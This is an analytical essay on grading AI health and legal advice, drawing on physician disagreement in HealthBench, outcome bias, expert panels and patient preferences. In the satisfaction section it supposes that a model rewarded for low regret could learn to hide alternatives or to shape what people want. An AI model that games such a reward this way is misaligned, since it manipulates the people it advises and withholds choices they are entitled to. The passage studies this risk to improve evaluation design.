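The largest study of this kind in medical AI uses HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 for testing language models. Physicians read a model's answer and decided whether it met a criterion, such as whether it sent the person to emergency care when it should have. Developers also use criteria like these to compute rewards in training. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyses 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one answer graded on one criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases.

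Agreement in 77.5% of cases sounds respectable, but much of it could arise by chance. Physicians said that the criterion was met 77% of the time. Two people who ignored the answers and said "met" at random 77% of the time would agree in about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

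This figure is approximate because a few cases had more than two graders. It is somewhat higher than the 0.22 to 0.29 that Korom and colleagues found among physicians looking for errors in Kenyan clinic notes, but still well below 1.

### What the unexplained part contains

Borgohain and Mariathas then asked where the variation in the judgments came from. Their statistical model divides it into three parts.

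| Source of variation | Share | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are more generous than others throughout |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Answers meet some criteria more often than others |
| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else |

The first row implies that the share of answers a physician passes typically differs from the average by only about 7 percentage points, which is reassuring for anyone who hires physicians as graders. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 points.

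The residual in the last row mixes at least three things, so it doesn't by itself show that physicians hold different and equally defensible views about particular cases. One of the three is the difference between the answers being judged. The model has no separate term for the case, so this difference goes into the residual even when both physicians agree that one answer plainly meets a criterion and another plainly fails it.

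An estimated 0.042 of the residual variance of 0.148, more than a quarter, comes from differences between answers that the physicians agreed about. Two yes-or-no judgments of the same case have a variance of 0.5 if they differ and 0 if they match, so a disagreement rate of about 22% produces a variance of 0.11 within cases. Differences in how generous the physicians are overall account for 0.004 of that. Subtracting the other 0.106 or so from the residual leaves 0.042.

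The rest is disagreement, which comes from both stable views and chance. One physician may always want a young adult with chest pain to go to hospital, while another always thinks a clinic is enough. A physician may also miss a sentence when tired and would grade the same answer differently another day. To separate the two, researchers would have to show the same physician the same case twice, and nobody did this for HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with abnormal but non-cancerous cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. From this, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that chance could make up 20% to 40% of the residual. Their figure is a guess carried over from a very different task, but it shows that chance could matter a good deal.

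Even a stable view isn't necessarily a legitimate one. A physician who learned an outdated rule in medical school will apply it consistently.

### Missing facts and unsettled medicine

Some of the disagreement seems to have an identifiable cause. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately labelled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation. Uncertainty is "reducible" when the person left out relevant facts or asked an ambiguous question, and "irreducible" when medicine has no settled answer.

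| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | (comparison group) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Suppose a woman asks a model whether she can take ibuprofen every day for a sore knee, without giving her age or mentioning her kidneys, and the model answers with a brief yes. One physician pictures a healthy 30-year-old and approves of the answer, while another pictures a 75-year-old and doesn't. The physicians may not disagree about the medicine, and would probably give the same grade if they knew who was asking.

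Borgohain and Mariathas are fairly pessimistic about how much supplying the missing facts could help, because the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. But that figure measures how well the labels predict which cases will divide physicians, not how much disagreement the missing facts would remove. Physicians disagreed in about 19% of cases across the three groups. If the rate in the last group fell to 13.2%, the overall rate would fall to about 13%, a reduction of nearly a third.

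That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the missing facts cause the whole difference. Physicians may also be grading conversations with missing facts on harder criteria, such as whether the model should have asked a question before answering. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, in the group of cases about seeking context. A fair test would add the missing facts to a random half of the conversations and have physicians grade both halves.

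The middle row is more surprising, because we might expect physicians to disagree most where medicine is unsettled. The interval allows for a small effect, up to a disagreement rate of about 16%. More importantly, these physicians were grading answers rather than choosing treatments. Two urologists could disagree about whether our man with prostate cancer should have surgery and still agree that an answer explains both options fairly. The cases about hedging, or expressing suitable uncertainty, had the lowest disagreement of any group, at 19.2%. The finding therefore suggests that physicians can often agree on whether someone has explained an open question well, but it doesn't show that they agree about what to do when the evidence is unclear. This makes it more useful to a developer who wants to grade explanations than to one who wants to grade recommendations.

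### The agreement ceiling

Disagreement among physicians also limits how well any grader can match them. Assume for now that each case has one true answer, and that each physician gets it wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Two physicians disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

2e(1 − e) = 0.225

which gives e ≈ 0.13. Each physician is wrong about 13% of the time. A perfect grader, one that always gave the true answer, would therefore match any one physician only about 87% of the time. This is the agreement ceiling.

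The ceiling changes how we should read a grader's score. Under the same assumptions, a grader that matched individual physicians 80% of the time would be wrong in about 10% of cases, making it more accurate than they are. A grader that matched them 95% of the time would have to be reproducing many of their mistakes. Borgohain and Mariathas report that HealthBench's designers found that the language model GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. If there is one correct answer and the model's errors are independent of the physicians' errors, the model is roughly as accurate as a physician.

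Both assumptions are doubtful. If physicians share a mistake, it doesn't show up as disagreement. Before the CAST trial, two cardiologists might well have agreed that a patient with extra heartbeats should take flecainide. The 13% therefore leaves out any shared errors, and a grader trained on the physicians' judgments could learn those errors.

And some cases may have no single true answer. The same 22.5% could arise in quite different ways.

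| What produces the disagreement | Best possible match with one physician | What a vote of three physicians achieves |
|---|---|---|
| One truth, which each physician misses 13% of the time | 87% | Reduces errors from 13% to about 5% |
| 55% of cases are clear and 45% divide the profession evenly | 77.5% | Nothing in the divided cases, where another three might vote the other way |
| 13% of the profession holds a defensible minority view in every case | 87% | Gives the majority view about 95% of the time |

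If we don't assume that each case has one correct answer, the ceiling describes how predictable physicians are. A grader does best by giving the answer that most physicians would give. If two randomly chosen physicians disagree 22.5% of the time, this strategy will match a randomly chosen physician between 77.5% of the time, if all the disagreement is in evenly divided cases, and 87% of the time, if the minority is the same size in every case. HealthBench can't show where in this range the ceiling lies, because 94.1% of its cases had exactly two graders, and a split between two people looks the same whether the profession is divided 50–50 or 87–13.

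More graders per case would help distinguish the second row from the others, but not the first from the third, because those two have votes that look identical and differ only in whether the minority is mistaken.

### Biopsies and interviews

Physicians disagree about diagnosis as well as AI. Specialists who examine the same tissue often reach different conclusions, even though diagnosis ought to be easier to agree on than management.

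In an American study by Elmore and colleagues, 115 pathologists read breast biopsies from a set of 240 and sorted them into four categories: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. According to *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, an evidence review, overall agreement was 75.3%. The pathologists called 2.2% of the benign samples and 17.1% of the atypia samples DCIS. Borgohain and Mariathas give the agreement on atypia as 48%. Whether a sample is called atypia or DCIS matters to the patient because doctors commonly treat DCIS with surgery.

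The answer key in this study also came from opinions. According to *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation*, three experienced pathologists read the 240 slides independently, then agreed on a diagnosis for each in several meetings and webinars. When a pathologist called a sample DCIS and the key listed it as atypia, we know only that she disagreed with the panel. It is reasonable to think the panel was usually right, but the procedure doesn't test this.

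Psychiatrists have no slide to examine, so in the field trials for DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions. *DSM-5*, a collection of commentaries by psychiatrists, gives a kappa of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (which includes dementia), 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder and 0.40 for alcohol use disorder. The kappa for major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, was 0.28, which was classed as "questionable" in the trials, according to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because patients can describe their mood differently on different days.

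These results suggest that the level of agreement depends heavily on the question, so a developer can't apply one figure for agreement among doctors to every task. A grader that matched psychiatrists' diagnoses 70% of the time might be poor for dementia but close to the best achievable for depression.

### Lawyers with the same file

There is much less evidence about lawyers. Each of the 481 lawyers in the forecasting survey chose a different case, so the survey can't show whether two lawyers would have agreed about the same case.

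Canadian Lawyer, a trade magazine, reports an experiment in which Wistrich and Rachlinski gave lawyers one of two versions of a personal injury file and told them that the client was anxious to settle. Of the lawyers who received the simpler version, 66% would have advised the client to accept the offer, compared with 44% of those who received the more complex version. The magazine treats the difference as evidence that people overvalue additional information.

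The disagreement within each group is at least as relevant here. If 66% of lawyers would recommend accepting, two lawyers chosen at random would give opposite advice 45% of the time (2 × 0.66 × 0.34). For the complex version, the figure is 49%, close to the maximum of 50% that would occur if lawyers were evenly split between the two options.

The lawyers disagreed far more than the physicians in HealthBench, but this does not show that lawyers generally disagree twice as much as physicians. The lawyers had to choose what to recommend, whereas the physicians had to say whether an answer met a stated criterion. Physicians choosing between surgery and monitoring might split just as evenly. The lawyers also judged only one file, and lawyers might agree almost unanimously about an offer that was obviously too low.

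Simulations with students have larger samples but don't measure how often neutral experts agree. Stark and Milyavsky had 468 students from twelve American law schools estimate a fair settlement for one injury case, but randomly assigned them to represent one side or the other, so the estimates also reflect the bias of representing a client. To estimate an agreement ceiling for legal advice, researchers would need many neutral lawyers to grade the same answers independently, as the physicians did for HealthBench. Separating statements of law from recommendations would also help, since lawyers may agree about a filing deadline nearly every time.

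### When reviewers know what happened

Expert review is supposed to avoid the problems of judging by outcomes. But reviewers often know the outcome, and it affects their judgment.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether the outcome of a case affects how physicians judge the care. They took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and the patient had suffered a temporary or permanent injury. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. The cases covered eight recognised kinds of complication, according to a 2011 summary of the same title on PSNet, a US government website about patient safety. The reviewers were 112 practising anaesthesiologists who didn't know the purpose of the study. They rated the care in each case as appropriate,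 less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers judged the care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent.

The reviewers may have had some reason to rate care lower when the injury was worse. A worse injury could be weak evidence of worse care, much as a lost trial is weak evidence of bad advice. A written case never contains everything, so a permanent injury might suggest that the anaesthetist was slow to react. But Baron and Hershey had already found that the outcome changed participants' ratings even when they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

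More recent studies find the same tendency, though not in every case. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* describes a June 2023 experiment with 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam. Each read six cases whose final sentence gave either a good or a bad outcome. On a scale of 1 to 10, where 5 or below means insufficient, the average score was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. Most of the supervisors' comments were about the trainee's process, so someone who read only the comments might have thought the outcome had little effect on the scores.

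*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome* found that 191 doctors, most of them in emergency medicine, rated care lower after a bad outcome in three of four cases. The exception was a headache case in which the researchers had designed the care to be excellent. One such case is far from conclusive, but it suggests that outcomes influence ratings most when the quality of care is debatable, which is when people most need a reviewer.

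Adding more reviewers doesn't solve this problem, because reviewers who all know that the patient was permanently injured will all tend to be harsher, and may agree with each other more as a result. *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988) reports that 42 anaesthesiologists who reviewed 48 reports of mishaps agreed about the care more than chance would explain. Agreement can exceed chance and still be weak, and because every report described a mishap, some of the agreement could have come from a shared reaction to knowing that something had gone wrong.

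The obvious remedy is to hide the outcome from the reviewers. HealthBench's physicians grade an answer to a conversation, and nobody knows what happened to the person afterwards. A law firm could ask a second lawyer to assess the advice to refuse $80,000, either before the trial or afterwards with the verdict removed from the file. But some reviews can't hide the outcome. The 30 physicians in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* had to judge how far medical care was responsible for 319 poor outcomes, which required knowing that the outcomes were poor.

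### Taking a vote

If experts disagree, a developer can ask more of them and take the majority view. When there is one truth and the errors are independent, this works very well. With physicians who are each wrong 13% of the time, a majority of three is wrong in about 4.6% of cases:

3e²(1 − e) + e³ ≈ 0.046

A majority of five experts is wrong in about 1.8% of cases. Having three physicians judge each of HealthBench's 29,511 cases would require about 88,500 judgments instead of 60,896. The extra work seems reasonable because it would remove nearly two-thirds of the errors.

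But a vote removes only the errors that experts don't share. When the profession is evenly divided on a case, the vote produces an answer that looks as definite as any other, even though a different panel might have chosen the opposite one. A model trained on these answers would get full reward for agreeing with one half of the profession and none for agreeing with the other.

### Talking until everyone agrees

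Experts can also discuss their differences. Unlike a vote, discussion lets one expert point out a feature that the others missed, but it can also let a senior or stubborn colleague get his way.

*Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* reports that 13 expert breast pathologists in the UK and Ireland individually judged whether each of ten difficult biopsies showed atypia. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After two meetings to discuss the same samples, they voted again, and the number of unanimous cases rose from two to four. They still disagreed on the other six.

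| Case | First vote (atypia–no atypia) | Second vote |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7–6 | 3–6 |
| 5 | 9–4 | 11–0 |
| 7 | 10–3 | 3–6 |
| 9 | 11–2 | 11–0 |

Only 11 or nine pathologists, depending on the case, voted the second time, which makes the results harder to interpret. In case 9, the two dissenters may simply have been absent. In case 4, the majority reversed, but this could have happened without anyone changing their mind if the four missing voters had all been in the original majority. Assuming nobody new joined, at least two pathologists must have changed their minds in case 5 and at least three in case 7.

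Case 7 poses the greatest problem for treating the majority vote as the correct answer. Before the meeting, the experts favored atypia by 10 to 3, but afterwards a majority favored the opposite finding. The discussion may well have corrected a mistake, but we can't know that from the votes alone.

### Keeping only the undisputed cases

The third remedy is to leave out cases on which experts disagree. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, used a version of it at the University of Oxford. To test whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about a set of symptoms, they needed to know the right decision for each set.

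Three doctors chose the best action for each of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. When they disagreed, they revised the scenario and tried again until all three agreed that the best action would be unambiguous to a trained professional. By adding or changing facts, they in effect removed the kind of reducible uncertainty that divided the HealthBench physicians.

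For the second half of the answer key, four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might involve. Bean and colleagues combined the four lists and counted an answer as correct if it named any condition on the combined list. Disagreement about possible conditions therefore made the list longer and the question easier, instead of leading to a rewrite as disagreement about the best action did.

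The study then gave these scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. Some used one of three language models from 2024, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

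The comparison between the groups is fairly reliable, because all of them were scored against the same answer key and a doubtful answer would have affected them all. The figure of 56.3% is harder to interpret. The four independent doctors listed conditions but, as Bean and colleagues describe it, didn't choose actions, so we don't know how often a doctor who hadn't helped write the scenarios would have chosen the same action as the three who had. If they would have agreed 95% of the time, the models did badly, but if the rate was 70%, some of the models' apparent errors were choices that a competent doctor might have made.

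Clear scenarios also leave out part of the job, which is asking for missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the person's first message left out information the model needed, even though the written scenario was complete. A developer who removes every question with missing facts gets cleaner grades but loses the chance to teach the model to ask for those facts.

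Other researchers select for agreement by relying on guidelines. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a test about lung cancer from a clinical guideline and its supporting evidence, and excluded scenarios in which the evidence didn't support a decision. Their automated method agreed with clinicians 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77, much higher than in HealthBench. But 68 of the 92 questions are about facts or explanations, and only seven concern decisions that the evidence partly supports. GPT-5, the best model they tested, scored 0.45 on those seven, compared with 0.68 on decisions that the evidence fully supports. Seven questions can't establish much, but if the pattern is real, models most need grading on the cases that are hardest to grade.

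Keeping only the cases on which experts agree can also leave in many disputed cases when few experts judge each one. Suppose we kept only the HealthBench cases on which two physicians agreed. If each case has one right answer and each physician misses it 13% of the time, only about 2% of the remaining answers would be wrong. But if 45% of cases divide the profession evenly, two physicians will agree on half of those by chance. These would make up 29% of the cases we kept (22.5 out of 77.5), and we could not tell them from the clear ones. If five physicians all had to agree, the share would fall to about 5%.

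A more selective approach is to keep the difficult case and grade only the parts that experts consider settled. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, tested a Google system that talks to patients by video, using actors and 20 scripted scenarios. Their scoring separated "non-negotiable" items, such as asking a patient with back pain about fever, chills and injected drugs, from "flexible" ones, where several styles were acceptable. After raters had scored the same consultations and reconciled their differences, the researchers fixed the scoring rules for the whole study. This should make the scores more consistent, but it makes them more accurate only if the raters settled on the right interpretation.

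Borgohain and Mariathas suggest keeping the full range of opinions rather than a single answer. The record for our man with prostate cancer might then show that six urologists in ten recommended surgery and four recommended monitoring, which would be more accurate than recording surgery as correct. He still wouldn't know whether the six had noticed something about his cancer that the four had missed, or just thought the risk of it spreading was worse than the risk of incontinence.

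## Studies of what patients and clients want

Even if all urologists agreed on the effects of prostate cancer surgery, they could still be right to give two men with identical tumours different advice. A result can't be scored until someone decides how much each part of it matters, and the person who has to live with it is best placed to decide. Researchers have tried to measure these preferences since the 1970s, often by asking people what they would give up to avoid a particular harm.

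### Giving up years of life

For some lung cancers, surgery may offer a better chance of surviving five years than radiotherapy, but a few patients die from the operation. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable tumours and found that most disliked any risk of dying immediately. When they combined these attitudes with survival data, radiotherapy was the better choice for several patients.

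The same researchers then studied cancer of the larynx. About 60% of patients who had the larynx removed were alive three years later, but they lost normal speech. Radiotherapy preserved the voice, but only 30 to 40% survived that long. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) asked 12 firefighters and 25 business executives, all healthy, about this trade-off. Their analysis indicated that about 20% would choose radiotherapy to keep their voices.

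Wise, Fried and colleagues, in *Speech and Survival*, objected that the volunteers did not have cancer and might think differently if they did. The criticism is fair, but *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life* also found that 20% of patients would give up some life expectancy to preserve their voice or their previous quality of life.

Patients who have had the treatment can differ even more. Silvestri, Pritchard and Welch (1998), in *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, interviewed 81 people who had already had chemotherapy. The interviewers described a woman who would live about four months without it and asked how much extra life would justify the side effects. If the side effects were severe, the median answer was nine months, but five patients would have accepted chemotherapy for one more week, and others would have refused it even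 for two more years. One of the five thought someone might discover a cure in that week.

Not everyone makes such trades. In a more recent experiment, reported in *Balancing benefits and risks in lung cancer therapies*, more than half of the respondents always chose the treatment with the best chance of survival. A developer who counted only deaths would probably serve these people fairly well, but would first have to identify them.

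### How researchers measure a trade-off

Few people can say offhand how many years of life they would give up to keep their voice, so researchers ask them to choose between two options and change one option until the choice becomes difficult.

McNeil and colleagues used a series of 50–50 gambles to find out how much a patient values different lengths of life. Suppose, with invented figures, that surgery kills 15% of patients at once and gives the rest ten years, while radiotherapy gives everyone seven years. Surgery offers 8.5 years on average, so it looks better. We give immediate death a value of 0 and ten years a value of 1, then ask the patient three questions:

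1. How many certain years would he accept instead of a coin toss between ten years and immediate death? If he says three, then three years are worth 0.5 to him.
2. How many would he accept instead of a coin toss between three years and ten? If he says five and a half, they are worth 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1.
3. How many would he accept instead of a coin toss between five and a half years and ten? If he says seven, they are worth 0.875.

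For this patient, surgery is worth 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 and radiotherapy is worth 0.875, so he should choose radiotherapy. A patient who valued every year equally would give seven years a value of 0.7 and choose surgery.

Two other methods measure how bad a particular condition is. Hathi, MacKay and colleagues (2025) used both in *Patient Perspectives of Quality Compared to Quantity of Life Regarding Orbital Exenteration* to ask patients about an operation that removes the eye and the surrounding tissue. The 51 patients had been treated for cancerous or precancerous skin growths on the head or neck.

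In the time trade-off, patients chose between ten years after this operation and a shorter life without it. Someone who is indifferent between ten years without the eye and seven with it gives life after the operation a value of 7/10, or 0.7. In the standard gamble, patients chose between ten certain years after the operation and a drug that would save the eye but might kill them. Someone who would accept a risk of death of up to 30% also gives life after the operation a value of 0.7, because

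value = 1 − highest acceptable risk of death

On average, the patients would give up 3.2 of the ten years, which implies a value of 0.68. In the gamble, they would accept an average risk of death of 40.6%, which implies 0.59. The starting points of the questions may have caused some of this gap, since the time trade-off began by asking patients to give up one year, while the gamble began with a 90% risk of death. The differences between patients were much larger. Eleven would give up no time to keep the eye, and five would give up nine of the ten years.

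Bursztajn and Hamm (1982), in *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, had already warned that different methods can give inconsistent answers. They suspected that a gamble involving death within a week might make patients look less cautious than one involving immediate death. A patient whose religion forbids suicide might also refuse any gamble on immediate death, and so appear more afraid of surgery than he is. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) found that describing the same odds as chances of living instead of chances of dying made surgery considerably more attractive relative to radiotherapy.

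These problems mean that a single patient's figure isn't reliable to the second decimal place, but they don't explain why one patient would give up nothing and another would give up nine years when both answered the same questions in the same order.

### Two men with the same odds

Suppose two men of 65 have the same prostate cancer and the same chances under each option. The survival and continence figures below are rounded from the ProtecT trial, and the worry figures are invented.

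| Chance of | Monitoring | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Not dying of prostate cancer within 15 years | 97% | 98% |
| Staying continent | 90% | 80% |
| Being free from worry about the cancer | 60% | 75% |

Each man divides 100 points among the three results according to how much they matter to him. Alan gives 80 to survival, 18 to continence and 2 to freedom from worry. Brian also gives 80 to survival, but 2 to continence and 18 to freedom from worry. The value of an option is the sum of each chance multiplied by its points:

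- Alan, monitoring: 0.97 × 80 + 0.90 × 18 + 0.60 × 2 = 95.0
- Alan, surgery: 0.98 × 80 + 0.80 × 18 + 0.75 × 2 = 94.3
- Brian, monitoring: 0.97 × 80 + 0.90 × 2 + 0.60 × 18 = 90.2
- Brian, surgery: 0.98 × 80 + 0.80 × 2 + 0.75 × 18 = 93.5

Alan should choose monitoring and Brian should choose surgery, although they value survival equally and face the same odds.

The same result also gets a different score for each man. If both have surgery and are alive at 80, incontinent but free from worry, Alan's result is worth 82 points and Brian's is worth 98. If both choose monitoring and are alive at 80, continent but worried, Alan's result is worth 98 and Brian's is worth 82. In each case, a hospital database would record the same outcome for both men.

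A developer could use average weights, 80 for survival and 10 for each of the others. Surgery then scores 1.3 points higher, so a model trained with this reward would recommend it to both men, even though it would be the wrong advice for Alan.

This crude calculation leaves out sexual function, for example, and assumes that leakage is equally bad whether or not a man is also worried. Alan's preference for monitoring is so slight that a small change in the odds could reverse it.

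### What doctors think patients want

Doctors often misjudge what their patients want, so they cannot reliably supply the weights themselves. Mulley and colleagues (2012) report in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* that doctors believed 71% of breast cancer patients considered keeping the breast a top priority, when only 7% of patients said so. Doctors also believed that living as long as possible was a top priority for 96% of patients considering chemotherapy, compared with 59% of patients who said it was.

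In *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life*, 46% of health professionals thought their patients would accept a shorter life to keep their larynx and quality of life, more than twice the share of patients who said they would. So we can't correct doctors' guesses about what patients want simply by assuming that doctors care too much about survival.

Mulley and colleagues argue that such mistakes usually go unnoticed. They describe Susan, a woman of 78 with heart failure and breast cancer, who dreaded surgery but had a breast removed on her doctor's advice. The operation went well, but she bitterly regretted it after learning that a friend had chosen hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else before the cancer troubled her. Susan's medical record would not have shown that anything had gone wrong.

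Patients also need accurate information before their preferences can guide a decision. In one study that Mulley and colleagues cite, nearly 90% of patients wrongly believed that a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries would reduce their risk of a heart attack. In a British trial, 48% of women with abnormal menstrual bleeding had surgery under usual care, compared with 38% of those who received information and an interview about their preferences. (One of the article's authors receives royalties from decision aids, the tools that provide this kind of help.)

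### Decision aids

A decision aid is a leaflet, video or program that sets out the options, gives the chances of benefit and harm, and helps people work out what matters to them. Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies, published its most recent review of these aids, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, in 2024. It covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions.

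One of its main measures is whether people made an informed choice that matched their values. If a man knows the risks and says that continence matters most to him, choosing monitoring counts as a success and choosing surgery does not. Researchers can assess this when he makes the decision, without waiting 15 years or knowing how he would have fared under the other option.

People who used decision aids were 1.75 times as likely to make such a choice as those who received usual care (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13). For example, if 30% of people made such a choice under usual care, about 52% would with an aid. The reviewers have only moderate confidence in this result, which comes from 21 of the trials. They are more confident that decision aids improve knowledge, by about 12 points out of 100.

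This measure is closer than survival to what a good adviser tries to achieve, but it relies on what people say they value. A decision aid that described incontinence in frightening detail could make continence seem more important and monitoring more attractive, and the patient's choice would still match their stated values.

### The client decides

In law, Rule 1.2 in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021) requires a lawyer to follow the client's decisions about the objectives of the case and whether to settle, and to consult the client about how to pursue those objectives. States adopt their own versions of these model rules, and the North Carolina State Bar has the same requirement on settlement. In a criminal case, the client also decides how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

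*Refusing to Settle* (2012), an article about clients who reject their lawyers' advice, notes that the model rules leave the settlement decision solely to the client. This rule applies even when the lawyer thinks the client is making a mistake.

Suppose the woman with the $80,000 offer would get $90,000 on average from a trial. If money were all she cared about, she should refuse the offer. But if finishing the case now were worth more than $10,000 to her, she should accept. She might want to avoid a year of litigation, or questions in open court about an old psychiatric illness. She might also want an apology from the driver, which a settlement can include but a jury generally can't order. Another client with the same injuries might want a public finding that the driver was at fault, and refuse even $95,000.

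A developer who scored the advice by the amount recovered would penalise a lawyer for helping the first client get what she wanted.

A client can still be wrong about the facts. If she refuses to settle because she believes a jury can make the driver apologise, her lawyer should correct her. But once she understands what a trial can and can't do for her, her lawyer has no better standard than her own aims for judging her choice.

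### Satisfaction and regret as the outcome

A developer might try to avoid this difficulty by asking people later whether they are satisfied with their decision or regret it. Alan and Brian would each apply their own weights, and nobody else would need to know them. This is probably the best reply to the argument so far. Satisfaction may be a reasonable measure of simple services, but it has several problems as a measure of advice about surgery or settlement.

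People can regret missing an alternative only if they know about it. Susan felt intense regret only after talking to her friend, though her doctor's advice was just as poor before the conversation. A model rewarded for low regret could therefore learn not to mention hormone therapy. Patients can also be content with bad care. In Kenya, for example, patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere.

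The Cochrane trials provide a more direct test. Decision aids left people better informed and probably led more of them to choose according to their values, but average regret was only 1.2 points lower, with a confidence interval from 3.1 points lower to 0.6 higher. Choosing according to one's values may do little for later happiness, or people may come to terms with most decisions, whether they made them well or badly. Either way, a developer who looked only at regret would conclude that decision aids achieved nothing.

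Preferences also change. All 81 patients in Silvestri and colleagues' study had accepted chemotherapy, but only 18 said they would choose it over supportive care for three more months of life, roughly its likely benefit. Some may not have known they had a choice, since only a quarter remembered anyone discussing supportive care. Others may have changed their minds because of the treatment. Patients who reported a worse quality of life during chemotherapy wanted a larger benefit before they would choose it again. A doctor who followed a patient's wishes might therefore get a poor rating from that patient later.

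*One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice from language models, notes a similar problem among investors, who overstate their tolerance for risk when markets rise and understate it after losses. An adviser who relies only on an investor's latest answer may therefore give advice that reflects recent market movements more than the investor's actual tolerance for risk.

Adaptation creates a harder problem, because the later judgment may be sincere and well informed. Suppose that Alan has surgery at 65, becomes incontinent and, after ten years of wearing pads, says that it hardly bothers him. If his view at 75 counts, continence deserved few points and the surgery was a good choice. But he cared a great deal about continence at 65, and by that standard he suffered a serious loss. He knows more at 75 about living with incontinence, but he has also had good reason to accept it. If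 he had chosen monitoring, he might be just as content at 75 and still dread leakage. His satisfaction can't show which weights the adviser should have used, because it depends partly on which option he chose.

Advice can also influence what people prefer. McNeil and colleagues' experiment on wording shows that an adviser can make surgery more attractive without saying anything false. Training a model to maximise satisfaction could lead it to change what people want or expect, if that is easier than giving better advice. People who die can't report their regret, so the worst results would be missing from the data.

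### Whether language models follow people's values

Asking people what they want and adjusting a model's advice accordingly could avoid some of these problems. Recent studies suggest that models' responses readily acknowledge people's values, but that those values don't always affect the advice much.

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) gave four models two medical cases, one in cancer care and one in cardiology. The study added statements such as a patient's wish to put quality of life before length of life, and each model rated how aggressive its recommended treatment was from 1 to 5. Every response included a statement that the patient's values had been taken into account. But the average ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4, depending on the model. For three of the four models, some of these changes didn't go in the direction the patient's statement implied.

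When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 gave an average rating of 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro gave 2.0. The choice of model could therefore affect the recommendation more than the patient's wishes did. This was a small pilot study, and the models rated their own advice. A small change in response to the patient's wishes could also be correct if the medical evidence strongly favoured one treatment. Asking GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before it answered didn't make it more responsive to them.

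Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, tested 12 models on 50 dilemmas, such as whether to detain a psychiatric patient or let them go home. Both options in each case were medically reasonable but served different values. In 24 of the cases, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the 25 participating physicians. The models were much more consistent when asked each question ten times. In about 82% of cases, the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times, and its answers varied no more where physicians disagreed.

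Chandak and colleagues worry that one widely used model would apply the same priorities to a very large number of patients, who would otherwise have seen doctors with different priorities. Consistency isn't a fault in itself, since a model that answered at random in cases where physicians disagree would match them better without helping any patient.

Both studies told the models what the patient wanted. Ariel and Laban (2026) did the same in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*. They wrote 230 requests for advice, including medical and legal ones, each with a definite goal. Raters mentally deleted the purely comforting sentences from each reply and judged whether enough useful advice remained. In the cases designed to tempt models into offering comfort or encouragement instead of help, the failure rate ranged from zero to 37.7%, and more capable models generally did better. When the person wanted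 only emotional support, some models gave unwanted practical advice in up to 41.9% of their replies. The test shows that people can quickly check a reply against a stated goal, but it doesn't show whether a model would discover a goal the person hadn't mentioned.

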